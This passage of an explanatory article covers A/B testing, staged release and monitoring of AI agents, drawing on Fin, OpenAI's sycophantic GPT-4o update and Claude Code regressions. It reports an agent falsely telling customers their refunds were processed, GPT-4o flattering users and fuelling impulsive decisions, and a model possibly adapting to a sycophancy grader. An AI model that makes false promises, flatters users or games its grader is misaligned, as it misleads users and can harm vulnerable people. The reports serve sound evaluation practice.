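But confirmed resolutions, where the customer clicked that the answer had helped, also rose, by about 0.4 points at the longer delays. Customers leaving out of impatience would lower that figure, so they can't explain the increase. Satisfaction scores showed no clear change. Tabacof's best explanation is that a slower reply seems to involve more effort. NYU's *Faster Isn't Better* describes similar research in which people rated a chatbot most useful when its replies were delayed by nine seconds.

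Tabacof gives no sample size. If customers normally confirmed 20% of resolutions, detecting a 0.4-point rise in the 1% arm would require about 80,000 conversations in that arm and eight million overall. But two other experiments found similar effects. One added delays to an older, faster bot that didn't use a language model. The other tested a change that happened to make Fin two seconds faster, and included an extra arm with the two seconds added back.

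Fin still made its agent faster, because it expected the businesses that pay for it to want quick replies, but it changed how it runs experiments. If a new version is also faster, Fin can add a third arm in which the new version has the old response time. In the invented shop, the harness change makes the agent slower because it has to wait for `cancel_order`, so a small rise in positive feedback might come from the delay alone. An arm with the old harness and a similar delay would help to separate the effect of the delay from the other effects of the harness change.

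Fin's best-known blocked release also came from a change that customers liked. In 2024, Fin gave its agent the full conversation instead of a summary. The agent then began making promises it couldn't keep, such as telling customers it had processed their refunds. A judge that checks for unsupported statements raised an alert, and Fin blocked the release.

On the podcast, Tabacof describes a failed experiment in which a longer history greatly increased positive feedback but also led to false promises about refunds. This is almost certainly the same case, since the change, the failure and the remedy all match. After about two months of work on the prompts, positive feedback rose roughly half as much in a second experiment as in the first, with no increase in unsupported statements. The false promises probably explain at least part of the difference, since customers who are told a refund is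 coming have good reason to click "that helped".

### GPT-4o and the limits of user approval

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

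The offline evaluations generally looked good, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. In such tests, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the new version because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

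OpenAI says its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour did warn that this version was sycophantic. It also reports that the version won its A/B tests because users came back more often. Either way, OpenAI had a qualitative warning and gave more weight to the quantitative results.

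During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, may have combined to cause the problem. The same kind of feedback then counted in the update's favour in the A/B test, so the test was poorly suited to revealing the harm.

Users' enthusiasm had already been a misleading signal. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), OpenAI's leaders began receiving emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The investigation summarised by The Decoder found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, although it doesn't tie all of them to the April update. Among hundreds of millions of users, even very serious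 harm to a few people would hardly change an average rating.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over issues such as deception or personality problems, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release.

When it tested GPT-5 later that year, OpenAI measured sycophancy directly in a random sample of live responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests, the main GPT-5 model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. An A/B test can therefore reveal this kind of harm if the developer measures it. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader scored the A/B tests, some of the improvement could come from the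 model adapting to that grader.

An agent that acts on a user's behalf can have the same problem as the chatbot GPT-4o. At the invented shop, a customer who receives a false confirmation may leave a good rating and learn the truth only when the kettle arrives. The shop's main metric, which counts further contact within seven days, would catch many of these cases but miss customers who give up and keep the kettle.

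### Why practitioners disagree about how often to test

Husain and Anthropic both reserve A/B tests for significant changes, Husain in more mature products and Anthropic once there is enough traffic. Fin runs A/B tests on nearly everything.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in traffic. In a two-week test, the invented shop could put about 7,000 conversations in each arm, enough to detect a change of roughly 2.3 points in its resolution rate. Moving a comma is very unlikely to have an effect that large. With a million conversations per arm, a company could detect a change of about 0.2 points. Tabacof says that Fin can now collect millions of samples in a few days, and that its A/B tests were less useful when it was smaller.

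For a similar reason, online experiments suit mature agents better than new ones. A new agent usually has few users and many obvious faults, which its developers can find with less effort by reading traces.

A small prompt change can still make an agent noticeably worse. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its coding agent, Claude Code, to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company removed the instruction four days after releasing it. This supports Fin's caution about small prompt changes, although here broader offline testing was enough to find the problem.

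Offline scores can also be wrong about which version is better. In one set of A/B comparisons at Meta, Li and colleagues found that their uncorrected offline score predicted a clear winner 72 times and got the direction wrong in 31 of them. Even Meta can't test every candidate live, because each test uses traffic, takes seven days to give a result and fills one of a limited number of slots. In a post in *Proof in Production*, rohitmalh treats live testing as a way to manage this risk after benchmarks and manual checks have removed the obvious faults.

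### Conditions for running an A/B test

An A/B test is only worth running if its result could change what the team does. The shop would fix false confirmations even if the fix had no effect on its resolution rate. But it still has a reason to test the new harness, which might have side effects such as the unnecessary handovers described earlier. A team that would keep the new harness whatever the test showed could release it gradually and monitor it instead.

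The cases above suggest five further conditions.

| Condition | How the shop can check it | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The change has passed the earlier tests | Run the regression suite and a backtest, and have an expert read some of the traces | Fix the failures or explain why the tests are wrong |
| The risk to customers is acceptable | Consider the worst plausible failure and whether staff could undo it | Limit what the agent can do, or require a person's approval |
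| There is enough traffic | Calculate the sample needed for the smallest effect that matters | Analyse only the affected requests, or rely on backtests and expert review |
| The result will arrive in time | Add the length of the test to the time the metric takes to settle | Use a faster measure with a good record, or release in stages |
| The metrics can show the harm the shop fears | Check that they would have caught a known past failure | Add a code check, a judge or an expert review |

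If a change is too risky to A/B test on 5% of customers, it is also too risky to release to all of them without a test. The shop has to make the change safer first, for example by letting the agent prepare large refunds but having an employee approve them. It could also try the change on staff or volunteers first, though they may behave differently from ordinary customers.

The shop can decide what size of effect matters by estimating how much money it would save. If its agent handles 1,000 requests a day, a one-point gain means it resolves ten more. If each unresolved request costs £5 in staff time, the gain is worth about £18,000 a year, which the shop can compare with the cost of running the test and keeping the change. If it can't detect an effect of that size, it could test several small changes together, but it wouldn't know which of them had worked. The GPT-4o case is a reason to test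 the combination anyway, since changes that look good separately can cause trouble together.

The shop also has to allow time for slow metrics. The 15-day comparison of cancellation requests described earlier would need another seven days to show whether the last customers come back. Those 22 days may be too long if the model's provider is about to withdraw the current version. Offline tests can be much faster. OpenAI's *Intercom's three lessons for creating a sustainable AI advantage* (2025) reports that Intercom, as Fin's maker was then called, had offline results for GPT-4.1 within 48 hours. Intercom then compared resolution rates and customer satisfaction in live tests, and completed the switch within days.

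The last condition is the easiest to overlook, because a test can run perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. To avoid relying on a single figure, Fin's team never knowingly releases a change that lowers the resolution rate or increases unsupported statements. It has also held back versions with clearly higher resolution rates because judges found problems such as worse handovers to staff.

Even with a suitable metric, an experiment may not detect a rare harm in time. Suppose the current agent cancels an order without consent in 0.1% of cancellation conversations. Detecting a rise to 0.2% would take about 24,000 conversations per arm, or 240 days if the shop's 200 cancellation requests a day were split evenly between two arms. A customer-satisfaction score wouldn't help. It would be better to have the harness block any cancellation until the customer presses a button to confirm it.

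### Staged release and monitoring

A staged release gives a new version to a small share of customers and increases that share only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from failures that earlier tests missed, whether or not the team has run an A/B test. After running a change in the background, Fin may expose 1% of traffic to it, then increase the share in steps, with health checks at each step.

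The rarer the failure a team is worried about, the longer each stage should last. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure with rate p at least once, the team needs about 3/p independent conversations, or 150 for a failure that occurs in 2% of them. Collecting 150 conversations would take 15 days at 1% of the shop's traffic, but a day and a half at 10%. A small shop may therefore need to start above 1%. The team also needs a check that detects the failure.

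Changing the new version's share of conversations during a release can distort the results. Suppose both versions resolve 70% of requests on Friday and 50% on Saturday, when requests are harder. The shop gives the new version 10% of Friday's 1,000 conversations and 50% of Saturday's 1,000. The new version's overall resolution rate is 53% (320 of 600), while the old version's is 63% (880 of 1,400). The new version appears ten points worse only because a larger proportion of its conversations were on Saturday. To avoid this, the shop should compare the versions within each day or stage, then combine the differences.

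Before the release begins, the team should decide what would make it stop the release and test that it can restore the old version. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI recognised the problem two days after completing the release. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. By then the update had reached ChatGPT's users, who numbered about 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A slower release would have exposed fewer people only if someone had been looking for sycophancy. Restoring the old version may not be enough for an agent that takes actions, because the shop would also have to find and reverse any wrong cancellations.

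After release, Fin monitors response times, errors and resolution rates, while LLM judges and people still review samples of conversations. New failure modes go into the next backtest. Heule and Katz describe a more detailed system for tool errors at Cursor. An unknown error always means a bug in the harness, so an alert goes off if any tool's rate of unknown errors exceeds a fixed limit. Other errors, such as an agent trying to open a file that doesn't exist, are normal up to a point, so Cursor compares their current rate with the usual rate for that tool and model.

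Overlapping releases make monitoring harder. Three changes made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026: the short-answer instruction, a lower default level of reasoning, and a bug that repeatedly discarded the agent's earlier reasoning. Each affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked inconsistent, and Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its internal use and evaluations didn't initially reproduce the problems.

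Anthropic has since promised broader evaluations, gradual releases and longer observation periods for changes that might make the agent less capable. A team making such a change could also keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version for several weeks. The new version would be a likely cause of a rise in complaints if they rose only among its users, but not if they rose equally in both groups.
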